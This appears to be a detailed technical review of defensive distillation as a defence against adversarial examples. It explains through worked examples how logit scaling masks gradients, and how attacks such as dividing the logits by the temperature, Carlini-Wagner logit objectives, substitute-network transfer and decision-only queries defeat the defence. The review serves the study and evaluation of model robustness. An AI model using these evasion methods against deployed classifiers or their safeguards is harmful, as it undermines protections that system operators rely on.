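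Logit growth also makes the soft labels less soft than the temperature suggests. Raising the temperature to 20 after training a teacher at $T = 1$ makes its probabilities much more even. In defensive distillation, however, the teacher trains at the high temperature from the start. If its logits become 20 times larger during training, dividing them by 20 gives the same probabilities as an ordinary network at $T = 1$. If the teacher's logits grow as much as those Carlini and Wagner measured, its labels at $T = 100$ are only about as soft as an ordinary network's at $T = 1.2$.

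This is hard to reconcile with the nearly even CIFAR-10 probabilities that Papernot and colleagues reported at $T = 20$ and $T = 40$. The probabilities would make sense if the researchers had trained the network at $T = 1$ and raised the temperature afterwards, but they don't specify whether they did. However, the gradients below $10^{-40}$ that they reported at $T = 100$ do suggest very large logits.

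### A worked example

Suppose an ordinary network gives an image the logits 5, 1 and 0 for three classes, the first of which is correct. Suppose also that brightening one pixel raises the second logit at a rate of 1 per unit of brightness and leaves the other two unchanged. The slope in the table is how fast the probability of the first class changes as the pixel gets brighter. The other rows assume that training has made the logits exactly $T$ times larger, so the second logit also responds $T$ times as strongly to the pixel.

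| Network | Logits | Softmax temperature | Probabilities | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | −0.017 |
| Trained at 20, before the reset | 100, 20, 0 | 20 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | −0.017 |
| Trained at 20, deployed | 100, 20, 0 | 1 | almost 1, $1.8 \times 10^{-35}$, $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$ | $-3.6 \times 10^{-34}$ |
| Trained at 100, deployed | 500, 100, 0 | 1 | almost 1, $1.9 \times 10^{-174}$, $7.1 \times 10^{-218}$ | $-1.9 \times 10^{-172}$ |

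The first two rows have the same probabilities and slope. While the temperature is still 20, the network is as sensitive to the pixel as an ordinary one, because the larger logits cancel the factor $1/T$. Papernot and colleagues expected training to lower the sensitivity, but in this example the return to $T = 1$ causes the whole reduction. The slope becomes about $5 \times 10^{31}$ times smaller, comparable to the reduction of more than $10^{30}$ they measured.

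The table shows exact values, but a computer has to round them. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format that Papernot and colleagues used is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, although some hardware rounds numbers below about $10^{-38}$ to zero. At $T = 20$, the second probability is large enough not to round to zero, and the third barely is. The first is already rounded to exactly 1, because the next smaller number in the format is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ below 1.

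At $T = 100$, the second and third probabilities and the slope all round to zero. The network outputs exactly 1, 0 and 0, and a tiny change to the pixel does not change that output. Carlini and Wagner found the same rounding for most images on a real distilled network. In 64-bit arithmetic, which can represent positive numbers as small as about $10^{-308}$, none of these values would round to zero.

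In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to zero once its logit is about 104 below the highest one. If training at $T = 100$ makes the logits 100 times larger, this happens when the gap in the ordinary network is about 1.04, which with two classes is a confidence of 74%. If training at $T = 20$ makes them 20 times larger, the gap has to be about 5.2, a confidence of 99.4%.

These thresholds could help explain why protection against JSMA levelled off at a lower temperature on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Ordinary MNIST networks assign nearly all the probability to one class for most images, so a moderate temperature is enough to flatten their output. The CIFAR-10 network's predictions were less confident, so many of its images would need a higher temperature.

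### Which gradients vanish

Distillation does not reduce every gradient to zero. At $T = 1$, the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the network's probability for that class minus the value in the label. Katzir and Elovici use this to compare untargeted and targeted attacks. An untargeted attack usually raises the loss for the correct class. In the last row of the table, the deployed network's probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 match the label, so all three gradients are zero.

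A targeted attack can instead lower the loss for a chosen wrong class. If the target is the second class, the label is 0, 1 and 0, and the distilled network's gradients are 1, −1 and 0. The first two are slightly larger in magnitude than in the ordinary network, where the gradients are about 0.976, −0.982 and 0.007. Katzir and Elovici conclude that defensive distillation can hide the gradient for the correct class but not the one towards a chosen wrong class.

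Carlini and Wagner nevertheless report that the gradient was almost always zero for the slow, targeted search of Szegedy and colleagues. The way software computes the loss may explain the difference. A program that rounds the target's probability to zero before taking the logarithm loses the gradient, while one that computes the loss directly from the logits gets the values above.

### Flat gradients without retraining

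The same arithmetic shows that a developer can flatten the gradients of an ordinary network without distilling it. Suppose the developer multiplies all the logits of a trained network by a positive number $k$, for example by multiplying the weights and biases that produce them. The largest logit is still the largest, so the predicted class stays the same for every input. The network therefore has the same accuracy and exactly the same adversarial examples as before.

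Its gradients do change. For an image with correct class $c$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L_k = k \sum_{i \neq c} P_i^{(k)} \, \nabla_x (z_i - z_c), \qquad P_i^{(k)} \le e^{-k(z_c - z_i)}$$

where $z$ stands for the original logits and $P_i^{(k)}$ for the probabilities after the multiplication. If the network classifies the image correctly, $z_c - z_i$ is positive for every wrong class. As $k$ increases, the exponential shrinks much faster than the factor $k$ grows, so the gradient approaches zero. With $k = 100$, the example network gets the logits 500, 100 and 0, as in the last row of the table, without a teacher, soft labels or any further training. Deploying the original network at a temperature of 0.01 has the same effect. Retraining is therefore needed to learn from the soft labels, but not to flatten the gradients.

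This is a derivation, but other researchers have stated parts of it and tested its consequences. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also notes that multiplying the logits leaves the classifier's decisions and adversarial examples unchanged, but in finite-precision arithmetic the gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD gets stuck.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) adds that when a gradient is rounded to zero, its sign is also zero. This supports the suspicion that rounding contributed to the failure of the fast gradient sign method on distilled networks. In experiments in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022), multiplying the logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 clearly changed a model's measured accuracy under PGD.

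Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, ran a direct test on text. They took a standard language model trained to classify film reviews and lowered its softmax temperature far below 1 at test time, which is equivalent to multiplying the logits. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%. These are the percentages it classified correctly under four attacks that change words or letters:

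| Attack | Ordinary model | Same model, enlarged logits |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39 | 37.71 |
| Textfooler | 17.82 | 54.35 |
| PWWS | 20.42 | 59.29 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11 | 65.60 |

Under Textfooler, the best of four standard adversarial training methods reached only 22.36%, so changing one number seemed to work far better than any of them. Raina and colleagues call the gain an illusion, and most of it disappeared when they corrected the model's confidence before attacking it. Attacks on images can adjust pixels by tiny amounts, but attacks on text can't do this with words. Instead, they try out changes and measure the effect on the model's probabilities, which hardly move when the model is almost 100% confident. The gain under BAE was much smaller, so the effect also depends on the attack.

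### What retraining adds

Even if flat gradients don't require a second network, the soft labels might still provide some protection of their own. Katzir and Elovici ran a comparison missing from the original paper, training a single network on hard labels at a high temperature and deploying it at temperature 1. They report that its accuracy and resistance to adversarial examples were similar to those of the full two-network method on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They give no figures, so small differences could have gone unreported. Their result agrees with the later work of Xuan and colleagues, who also saw a standard attack fail after high-temperature training without a teacher.

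Training at a high temperature seems to change more than the scale of the logits. Carlini and Wagner report that the fast gradient sign method still failed against a distilled network after they divided its logits by $T$, though they could not explain why. If distillation had only enlarged the logits, this division would have undone its effect, and the method should have fooled the network as easily as it fools an ordinary one.

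One possible reason is that an untargeted attack has no clear direction even when the gradient isn't zero, an effect Xuan and colleagues described. Raina and colleagues also report that raising the temperature during training gave their text classifiers some real robustness, unlike the illusory robustness they produced at test time. Neither finding depends on soft labels.

### What the defender must have

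A developer who wants to use defensive distillation needs the training data, because both networks learn from it. They also need enough control over training to set the temperature and replace each single-class label with a list of probabilities. Being able to run someone else's finished model without limit isn't enough. The developer needs the time and hardware for two training runs, and Katzir and Elovici note that one run can take several days on many graphics processors for a modern network.

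Papernot and colleagues also limited the method to networks that output probabilities for which a temperature can be defined, as with a softmax. They expected that applying it to other kinds of machine learning models would take further research. Tasks other than classification would need a substitute for the class probabilities, and the researchers didn't think one would be easy to find.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* shows how these requirements can rule the method out. Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers that they had trained through online services, including Amazon's and Google's. With Amazon's service, they uploaded the MNIST images, chose a model type and kept the default settings. The classifier was 92.17% accurate, and they could not improve it because the training was automatic. With Google's service, they could specify only that the task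 had several classes.

The researchers had to train a network on their own machines to test the defence, because the hosted services didn't let them control the training and didn't offer defensive distillation or any functions from which they could build it. At Amazon, the type of output wasn't the obstacle, since the documentation indicated that the model was a multinomial logistic regression, which is similar to a single softmax layer.

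The researchers could approximate adversarial training on Google's service because that defence can work through the training data alone. They periodically uploaded a large batch of adversarial examples, whereas the proper method generates new ones at every training step. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of ordinary test images and every adversarial image from the strongest version of their black-box attack. They could not even approximate defensive distillation, because they could not set the temperature. Customers of such a service can still alter or screen images before sending them, which requires no access to the model's training or weights.

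## The attacks that defeated it

Two kinds of attack defeated defensive distillation. The first recovers usable gradients from the distilled network by undoing or bypassing its softmax. In the second, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a different network, or searches for them using only the distilled network's outputs, and so doesn't need its gradients.

### Reviving the saliency map attack

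In their July 2016 note, Carlini and Wagner investigated why JSMA, the attack used in the original tests, had failed. For each pair of pixels, JSMA computes how much brightening the pair would change the target class's score ($\alpha$) and the sum of all the other classes' scores ($\beta$). It considers only pairs with a positive $\alpha$ and a negative $\beta$, and picks the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$.

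The scores can be probabilities or logits, and JSMA fails on a distilled network with both, for different reasons. The probabilities barely respond to small changes, as in the earlier worked example, so their derivatives round to zero and the attack has no pair to choose.

The logits do respond, but JSMA treats a change in any class's logit as equally important. Raising the least likely class's logit from −100 to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero, while lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 could change the network's answer. JSMA would reject a pixel if changing it raised the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, even though the change would help.

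Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this weakness by making the logits about $T$ times larger, but this can't be the whole explanation. If every logit grew by the same factor $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would grow by $k$ and $-\alpha\beta$ by $k^2$ for every pair, so JSMA would pick the same pixels in the same order. Since the logit version works well on ordinary networks, distillation probably also changes how the logits move relative to one another, but their note doesn't measure this change.

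Their remedy was to divide the logits by $T$ again before computing the probabilities:

$$\hat{F}(x) = \text{softmax}(Z(x)/T)$$

A white-box attacker can divide the logits $Z(x)$ by the distillation temperature on a private copy of the network. The resulting adversarial examples still work on the deployed network because the division doesn't change which class has the highest score. Carlini and Wagner also replaced the product $-\alpha\beta$ with the difference $\alpha - \beta$ and changed one pixel at a time.

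The ten probabilities sum to 1, so $\beta$ equals $-\alpha$ when the scores are probabilities. The difference is then $2\alpha$, and the attack picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. The original product would be $\alpha^2$, which would lead to nearly the same choices. This suggests that the division by $T$ accounts for most of the attack's success.

On an MNIST network distilled at $T = 100$, the modified attack reached the target class 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average, less than 5% of the image. The unmodified attack had succeeded 0.45% of the time in the original tests. The modified attack also worked at the other temperatures between 1 and 100.

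Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner had adapted the attack to distilled networks, and they acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, so the result doesn't mean that distillation makes a network easier to fool. The original JSMA succeeded on about 96% of attempts against an ordinary network.

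### Comparing logits directly

Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, published in 2017, describes three attacks that don't use the softmax at all. To turn an image $x$ into an adversarial example of class $t$, Carlini and Wagner look for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

$$f(x') = \max\left( \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \; -\kappa \right)$$

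The first term keeps the change small. The function $f$ measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit. With $\kappa = 0$, the setting for the main experiments, $f$ reaches zero when the two logits are equal. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attack searches for the smallest $c$ that produces the target class.

Enlarging the logits doesn't stop this attack. If every logit is 100 times larger, $f$ and its gradient are also 100 times larger, so dividing $c$ by 100 gives exactly the same optimization problem. In the earlier three-class example, the second class's logit is 4 below the first's in the ordinary network and 400 below in the network trained at $T = 100$. Brightening the pixel closes this gap at a rate of 1 in the ordinary network and 100 in the distilled one, so the attacker needs the same change in both.

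Carlini and Wagner chose this $f$ after comparing seven candidates on an ordinary MNIST network. The attack using it succeeded on all 1,000 test cases. When they computed the same difference from probabilities instead of logits, the attack reached randomly chosen targets only 44% to 74% of the time, depending on how it kept pixel values in the allowed range. The softmax therefore hinders some attacks even without distillation.

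They explain this by following the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The target's logit rises almost steadily along the line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep near the end. For one of the weaker candidates, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ works well at both points.

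The basic attack minimises the $L_2$ distance. For $L_0$, the attacker runs it repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel whose change contributes least, until the attack no longer succeeds with the remaining pixels. For $L_\infty$, the attack penalises only the part of each pixel's change that exceeds a threshold. When all the changes are below the threshold, it lowers the threshold by 10% and tries again.

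All three attacks succeeded every time against MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks distilled at $T = 100$. These are the mean distances for randomly chosen target classes:

| Distance | Dataset | Undistilled | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels) | MNIST | 16 | 19 |
| $L_0$ (pixels) | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| $L_2$ | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 |
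| $L_\infty$ | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added "almost no value". This is fair for MNIST, where the distances grew by 12% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances grew by about 80%, a noticeable relative gain, but the changes to the image are still faint. An $L_\infty$ distance of 0.023 is about 6 of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values, compared with about 3 for the undistilled network.

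Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, found a smaller gain from distillation. Their attack uses the same comparison of logits, but it limits the change to each colour value instead of minimising the total change. To reach nearly every target on CIFAR-10, the attack needed a limit of about 9 steps on distilled networks and 7 on an undistilled one.

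The new attacks also showed that the original robustness figure for MNIST was misleading. Papernot and colleagues had estimated that an attacker needed to change 13.79% of the pixels, about 108, to get any wrong answer from a network distilled at $T = 20$. When Carlini and Wagner tried every wrong class and kept the easiest, they needed to change only 10 pixels on average for a network distilled at $T = 100$, and 8.5 for one trained without distillation.

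Finally, they trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and measured the mean $L_2$ distance to adversarial examples with random targets. Temperature and distance had almost no correlation (−0.05), even though JSMA's success rate fell sharply as the temperature rose, as in the original tests. This test used only MNIST, so temperature may still have contributed to the larger distances on CIFAR-10.

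### The fast gradient sign puzzle

Dividing the logits by $T$ also makes the slow search of Szegedy and colleagues work again, but not the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the second attack still fails. They give no success rates, and the note they cite by Papernot and McDaniel describes only the ordinary attack, without the division.

The failure of the *ordinary* attack is easier to explain. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, distilled networks at $T = 50$ and inspected the images that the fast gradient sign method produced. On two of their three datasets, including MNIST, the gradients had vanished and most of the "adversarial" images were identical to the originals. This supports the suspicion that the method failed in Papernot and McDaniel's test because its gradients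 were rounded to zero.

Ross and Doshi-Velez then tried the targeted version of the attack. Its gradients didn't vanish, so there was no need to divide the logits. The distilled networks were about as vulnerable to it as the others.

This makes Carlini and Wagner's result more puzzling, because they also define the method in its targeted form. A difference in how the two groups' software computed the loss could explain why only one group saw zero gradients, but not why the attack still failed after the division. Xuan and colleagues' finding that high-temperature training leaves an attack without a clear direction wouldn't explain that failure either, since they saw the effect only in untargeted attacks.

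The failure of this attack is weak evidence that a network is robust, because the attack takes a single step and doesn't adjust its direction. Even on an ordinary MNIST network, the targeted version reached a random target only 42% of the time in Carlini and Wagner's tests, while their own attacks always succeeded.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking hides or destroys a classifier's useful input gradients without correcting its errors. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, whose authors include Papernot and McDaniel, two of the inventors of defensive distillation. They give the example of replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an input the class of the most similar stored example and has no useful gradient. They argue that defensive distillation also masks gradients, because it shrinks them near each training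 image.

The wrong answers remain because the predicted class depends only on which logit is highest, whereas the gradient describes only how the output changes very close to one image. Suppose the correct class's logit lead over a single rival falls steadily from 4 to 0 along a straight line from an image to an adversarial example. In an ordinary network, the probability of the correct class then falls gradually from 98% to 50%.

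If the logits are 100 times larger, the probability stays above 99% for almost the whole distance and drops to 50% in about the last 1%. Both networks switch to the wrong class at the same point, but the output of the network with larger logits is flat at the original image, so it can't be used there to find which direction leads to the wrong class.

Developers can mask gradients without meaning to. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* describes a CIFAR-10 network trained with a different defence. Its gradient was zero for almost every input value, and PGD was ineffective against it until the researchers divided the logits by a constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) reports masking that was hard to detect without rescaling the logits, in a form of adversarial training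 that gives some training examples more weight than others.

A rescaling attack has to find a suitable constant. The first of these papers avoids this by dividing one logit gap by another, so multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change the result. The numerator is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct class's logit, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits overall. The attacker tries to make this ratio positive, which happens when a wrong class overtakes the correct one.

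### Attacks through another network

An attacker can get around a defence that only hides gradients by using gradients from another network. The black-box attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* starts from a small set of images, such as ten of each digit. The attacker uses the target network to label them and trains a substitute on those labels. They then use the substitute's gradients to alter each image in a direction that strongly affects its output, and label the new images with the target too. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The substitute gradually learns where the target switches from one class to another.

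The researchers tested defensive distillation on MNIST networks trained at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they ran it directly on the distilled networks, but it succeeded at all three temperatures when they ran it on a substitute model and sent the resulting images to the distilled networks. They suggest the attack worked because the substitute isn't distilled and still has the gradients the attack needs.

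The attacker did better with less access to the network, which is a strong sign of gradient masking. A white-box attacker could have found the same adversarial images, so they were there to find, and the direct attack missed them because its search method was poor.

The researchers saw a similar pattern in one version of adversarial training, but not in another. They trained networks on adversarial examples with changes of 0.15 or 0.3 per pixel and then attacked both with changes of 0.3:

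| Change used in training | Direct attack succeeds | Attack through a substitute succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |

Training on the smaller changes mostly made the direct attack less effective, while training on the larger ones blocked both attacks at that size. The protection from training on larger changes also had limits: when the researchers increased the attack size to 0.4, the direct attack succeeded 29.56% of the time. They concluded that defending against changes of a definite size is more promising than reducing sensitivity to extremely small ones.

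Ross and Doshi-Velez reached a similar conclusion about distillation by testing each of their networks on adversarial examples made for the others. The distilled networks did no better than undefended ones, and often did worse. Their apparent robustness disappeared when the examples were made using a network with non-zero gradients.

Carlini and Wagner made transfer more reliable by using the constant $\kappa$ in their objective. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack stops when the target class's logit is barely the largest, but with $\kappa = 20$ it continues until that logit exceeds every other by 20. A second network is more likely to misclassify an adversarial example that the first misclassifies so confidently.

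They first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training images. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$.

Distillation therefore made transfer somewhat harder. The difference is hard to interpret, because a higher $\kappa$ generally requires a larger change to the image, and Carlini and Wagner don't report how large the changes were. They argue that any successful defence has to block transfer, because otherwise an attacker can make adversarial examples on an easily attacked network and use them on the defended one.

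Liu and colleagues studied an attacker who sees the distilled network's probabilities but not its logits. In exact arithmetic, the missing logits would make no difference, because probabilities contain the same comparison:

$$\log F_i(x) - \log F_j(x) = Z_i(x) - Z_j(x)$$

In a distilled network, however, many of the probabilities round to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Adding a tiny constant to each probability avoids the infinity but doesn't recover the lost information. At $T = 5$, this attack reached its target only about 20% of the time. Adding random noise to the image at every step raised the success rate to more than 85%. At $T = 100$, the noisy attack succeeded only about 35% of the time.

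High temperatures hinder this attacker, but the attacker can again get around the problem with transfer. Liu and colleagues made adversarial examples on a network distilled at $T = 5$, and the examples worked almost as often against networks distilled at higher temperatures. The attacker needs access to a low-temperature network for the same task.

### Attacks that see only the predicted class

An attacker can also attack the distilled network directly without gradients or probabilities. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted class.

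The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and gradually brings it closer to the original, whereas most attacks start from the original and look for a small change that causes a misclassification. An untargeted attack can start from random pixels, while a targeted one starts from an image that the network assigns to the target class.

At each step, the attack moves the current image in a random direction without changing its distance from the original. If the network still misclassifies the image, the attack then moves it slightly towards the original. The attack keeps each change only if the network still gets the image wrong. Over many steps, the image moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers and gets closer to the original.

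The attack adjusts its own step sizes. When random sideways moves are small enough for the boundary to look nearly flat, about half of them should still produce a wrong answer. The attack takes smaller sideways steps if far fewer do, and larger ones if half or more do.

Brendel and colleagues ran the untargeted version on networks with the same design as Carlini and Wagner's. They report the median squared change per input value, which the table also converts into an ordinary $L_2$ distance:

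| Dataset | Network | Median squared change | $L_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Undistilled | 0.0036 | 1.68 |
| MNIST | Distilled | 0.0042 | 1.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | Undistilled | 0.0000056 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distilled | 0.000013 | 0.20 |

With distillation, the distance to the adversarial examples found by the Boundary Attack grew by about 8% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner also found almost no difference on MNIST and a somewhat larger one on CIFAR-10. The Boundary Attack never uses a gradient, so gradient masking can't explain the CIFAR-10 increase. Distillation may have moved the adversarial examples slightly further away on CIFAR-10, although two networks can also differ because of chance in training.

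The Boundary Attack's main drawback is that it needs many queries. On a larger network that classifies ordinary photographs, it took about 1.2 million predictions per image to converge, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took 16,000 predictions and the same number of gradient computations. The Boundary Attack needs far fewer predictions if the attacker only wants a change that people can't see.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes a more efficient attack that also uses only the predicted class. It estimates the direction of the boundary from the network's predictions for batches of slightly altered images. On a distilled MNIST network, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, it succeeded 86% of the time with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Under the same limit, it succeeded only 11% of the time with 50,000 queries against a network from Mądry and colleagues that was trained on adversarial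 examples.

### Does distillation stop untargeted attacks?

Katzir and Elovici partly disagree with the usual verdict, arguing that defensive distillation fully protects against untargeted attacks and fails only against targeted ones. They argue that Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded because it was targeted, and that it did not need to be so sophisticated.

The main test used a small network trained to tell apart two randomly chosen MNIST digit classes and distilled at $T = 30$. The untargeted fast gradient sign method failed, as did a version that takes many small steps. The targeted versions of both attacks succeeded, and so did Carlini and Wagner's attack. This fits the accompanying analysis of the loss, in which distillation hides the gradient for the correct class but not the one towards a chosen wrong class.

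JSMA is an exception, since it is targeted and still fails. Katzir and Elovici attribute this to an untargeted part of the attack, which tries to lower the probability of the correct class. There is a simpler explanation. JSMA follows the target's probability $F_t$, whereas a targeted loss uses its logarithm, and the two gradients are related by

$$\nabla \log F_t = \frac{1}{F_t} \nabla F_t$$

In a distilled network, $F_t$ and its gradient are both tiny, but the gradient of $\log F_t$, which is the gradient of $F_t$ divided by $F_t$, is of ordinary size or larger. An attack that uses the gradient of $\log F_t$ can therefore work where JSMA fails, provided the software doesn't round $F_t$ to zero first.

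Katzir and Elovici have good evidence that simple targeted attacks can defeat distillation, which Ross and Doshi-Velez had already observed but not explained. Katzir and Elovici's claim that the method protects against untargeted attacks has much weaker support. Their own test used only two classes, which leaves only one wrong answer, so every successful targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one.

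When there are more than two classes, an untargeted attacker, who will accept any wrong answer, can run a targeted attack on each wrong class and keep the result closest to the original image. Carlini and Wagner did this on distilled networks and always succeeded. The mean $L_2$ distance from the original was 1.7 on MNIST and 0.36 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.36 and 0.17 without distillation. The Boundary Attack's results on distilled networks were also untargeted.

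Katzir and Elovici accept that attacks through a substitute network also work. They explain that distillation hides the gradient only where the network is right. If an altered image is already on the wrong side of the boundary, distillation just makes the network more confident in the wrong answer. This is a reasonable explanation of why the attacks transfer, but it also means that distillation doesn't remove the wrong answers.

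The mathematical proof for defensive distillation is narrower than the conclusion drawn from it. It shows that the gradient for the correct class approaches zero as the temperature rises without limit. At any finite temperature the gradient is tiny but not zero, and it disappears only because the computer rounds it to zero. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* shows that dividing the logits can make an untargeted attack work again on another network whose gradients had vanished.

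The best evidence on their side is that the fast gradient sign method fails after the same division, for unexplained reasons, and that Xuan and colleagues found that untargeted attacks lose their direction after high-temperature training. These results support the narrower claim that distillation can stop standard attacks that follow the loss for the correct class. An attacker can get around this defense by following a different loss.

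Katzir and Elovici also argue that no defence can block targeted attacks without making the network unable to learn, because the attacks use the same kind of gradient as training. But a network can have useful gradients and still require a large change to the input before it gives a wrong answer. In the *HopSkipJumpAttack* tests, a white-box attack followed an adversarially trained network's gradients in many small steps, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, and succeeded only 7.4% of the time.

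## Later versions of the method

In 2017 Papernot and McDaniel responded to these attacks by revising defensive distillation to add an output class to the network. Other researchers have since combined distillation with adversarial training. The combined methods resist strong attacks much better, and in experiments that remove one ingredient at a time, most of the gain comes from the adversarial examples rather than the soft labels.

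### The 2017 revision

Papernot and McDaniel wanted to fix the original method's gradient masking and its vulnerability to attacks through a substitute network. They still train two networks in turn, but they change the labels, the loss and the temperature.

The first network trains on hard labels at $T = 1$ with dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to reduce overfitting. Papernot and McDaniel leave it on afterwards and run each training image through the network $N$ times, with different units missing each time. If the logits vary a lot between passes, the network is unsure about the image. The measure of uncertainty is the total variance of the logits:

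$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{m} \sum_{j} \left( z_j^m(x) - \bar{z}_j(x) \right)^2$$

Here $z_j^m(x)$ is the logit of class $j$ on pass $m$, and $\bar{z}_j(x)$ is its average over all the passes.

The second network has one extra output, an outlier class for inputs unlike the training data. Its label for each training image splits the probability between this class and the correct one:

$$k_j(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha \, \sigma(x)/\sigma_{\max} & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct class} \\ \alpha \, \sigma(x)/\sigma_{\max} & \text{if } j \text{ is the outlier class} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

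$\sigma_{\max}$ is the highest uncertainty of any training image, and $\alpha$ was 0.9 in the main test. If an image has half the maximum uncertainty, its training label assigns 0.55 to the correct class and 0.45 to the outlier class. The label for the most uncertain image assigns 0.1 to the correct class and 0.9 to the outlier class, so the network learns to reject that image even though it is genuine.

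These labels omit the information that the original paper credited with the protection, namely which other classes an image resembles. In that paper's example of a badly written 7, the 0.4 assigned to "1" would go to the outlier class instead, so the second network would learn how uncertain the classification is but not that the image resembles a 1.

Shortly before the revision, Grosse and colleagues, including Papernot and McDaniel, had introduced their own outlier class in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), but they trained it on adversarial examples. The revision needs only ordinary images. Papernot and McDaniel considered this its most appealing feature because it makes the defence less likely to depend on one kind of attack.

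They expected the outlier class to help against fairly large changes to an image. For smaller ones, they added a penalty to the loss. Let $d(x)$ be the highest logit among the wrong digits, leaving out the outlier class, minus the logit of the correct digit. The penalty is

$$-\gamma \max(d(x), \kappa)$$

with $\gamma = 0.0005$ and $\kappa = 40$. The purpose is presumably to make the correct class win by a wide margin, but the printed formula doesn't do this. It is constant unless a wrong class leads the correct one by more than 40, and minimising the loss would then widen that lead. The formula would make sense with a plus sign in front and $-\kappa$ inside, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. It would then reward the network for raising the correct logit until it was 40 above those of the other digits. Their probabilities would be at most about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, which would bring back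 some of the flatness that the revision was supposed to remove.

Both networks stay at $T = 1$ throughout, so the temperature no longer enlarges the logits.

This version changes only the network's output layer, whereas the 2016 method left the architecture unchanged. In the nine-layer MNIST network, an eleventh output would add 201 weights to the existing 312,202.

### How far the revision has been tested

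Papernot and McDaniel tested the revision on a small convolutional network for MNIST, using 20 dropout passes. The defended network classified 97.28% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 98.41% for the same architecture without the defence. It put fewer than 1% of ordinary images in the outlier class.

Papernot and McDaniel used the fast gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, JSMA, and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack called AdaDelta. These attacks fooled an undefended network 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time, respectively. An attack on the revised network counted as a failure if the network gave either the original class or the outlier class.

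Against the first two attacks, the network handled a large fraction of the images correctly when the $L_2$ distance was below 4. Changing every pixel by about 0.14 of its range produces a distance of 4, as does turning 16 pixels from black to white. Beyond a distance of 5, the changes began to alter the digit that a person would see. The AdaDelta attack still succeeded at some settings, with its confidence constant $\kappa$ between 2 and 2.5.

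To check for gradient masking, Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the target network with adversarial examples made on two substitute networks, one undefended and one with the revised defence. Both substitutes had the target's architecture and training data, which favours the attacker. If the defence only hid gradients, these transferred examples should have worked better than direct attacks, as they did against the 2016 method. But the success rates were similar, and the target was slightly more likely to put the transferred examples in the outlier class than the direct ones. This is decent evidence that the revision doesn't mask gradients as the original did, though it doesn't rule out adversarial examples that all three attacks are too weak to find.

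Papernot and McDaniel call the evaluation preliminary. It covers only MNIST, and they ran the two slower attacks on fewer images. They also give no results without the penalty, so it isn't clear how much each change contributes.

Carlini and Wagner had asked anyone proposing a defence to run a powerful attack directly on the defended network, and to show that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network don't transfer to it. The revision's evaluation includes both kinds of test, but Papernot and McDaniel discuss only values of $\kappa$ around 2. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, $\kappa$ had to reach 40 before every example transferred to a distilled network.

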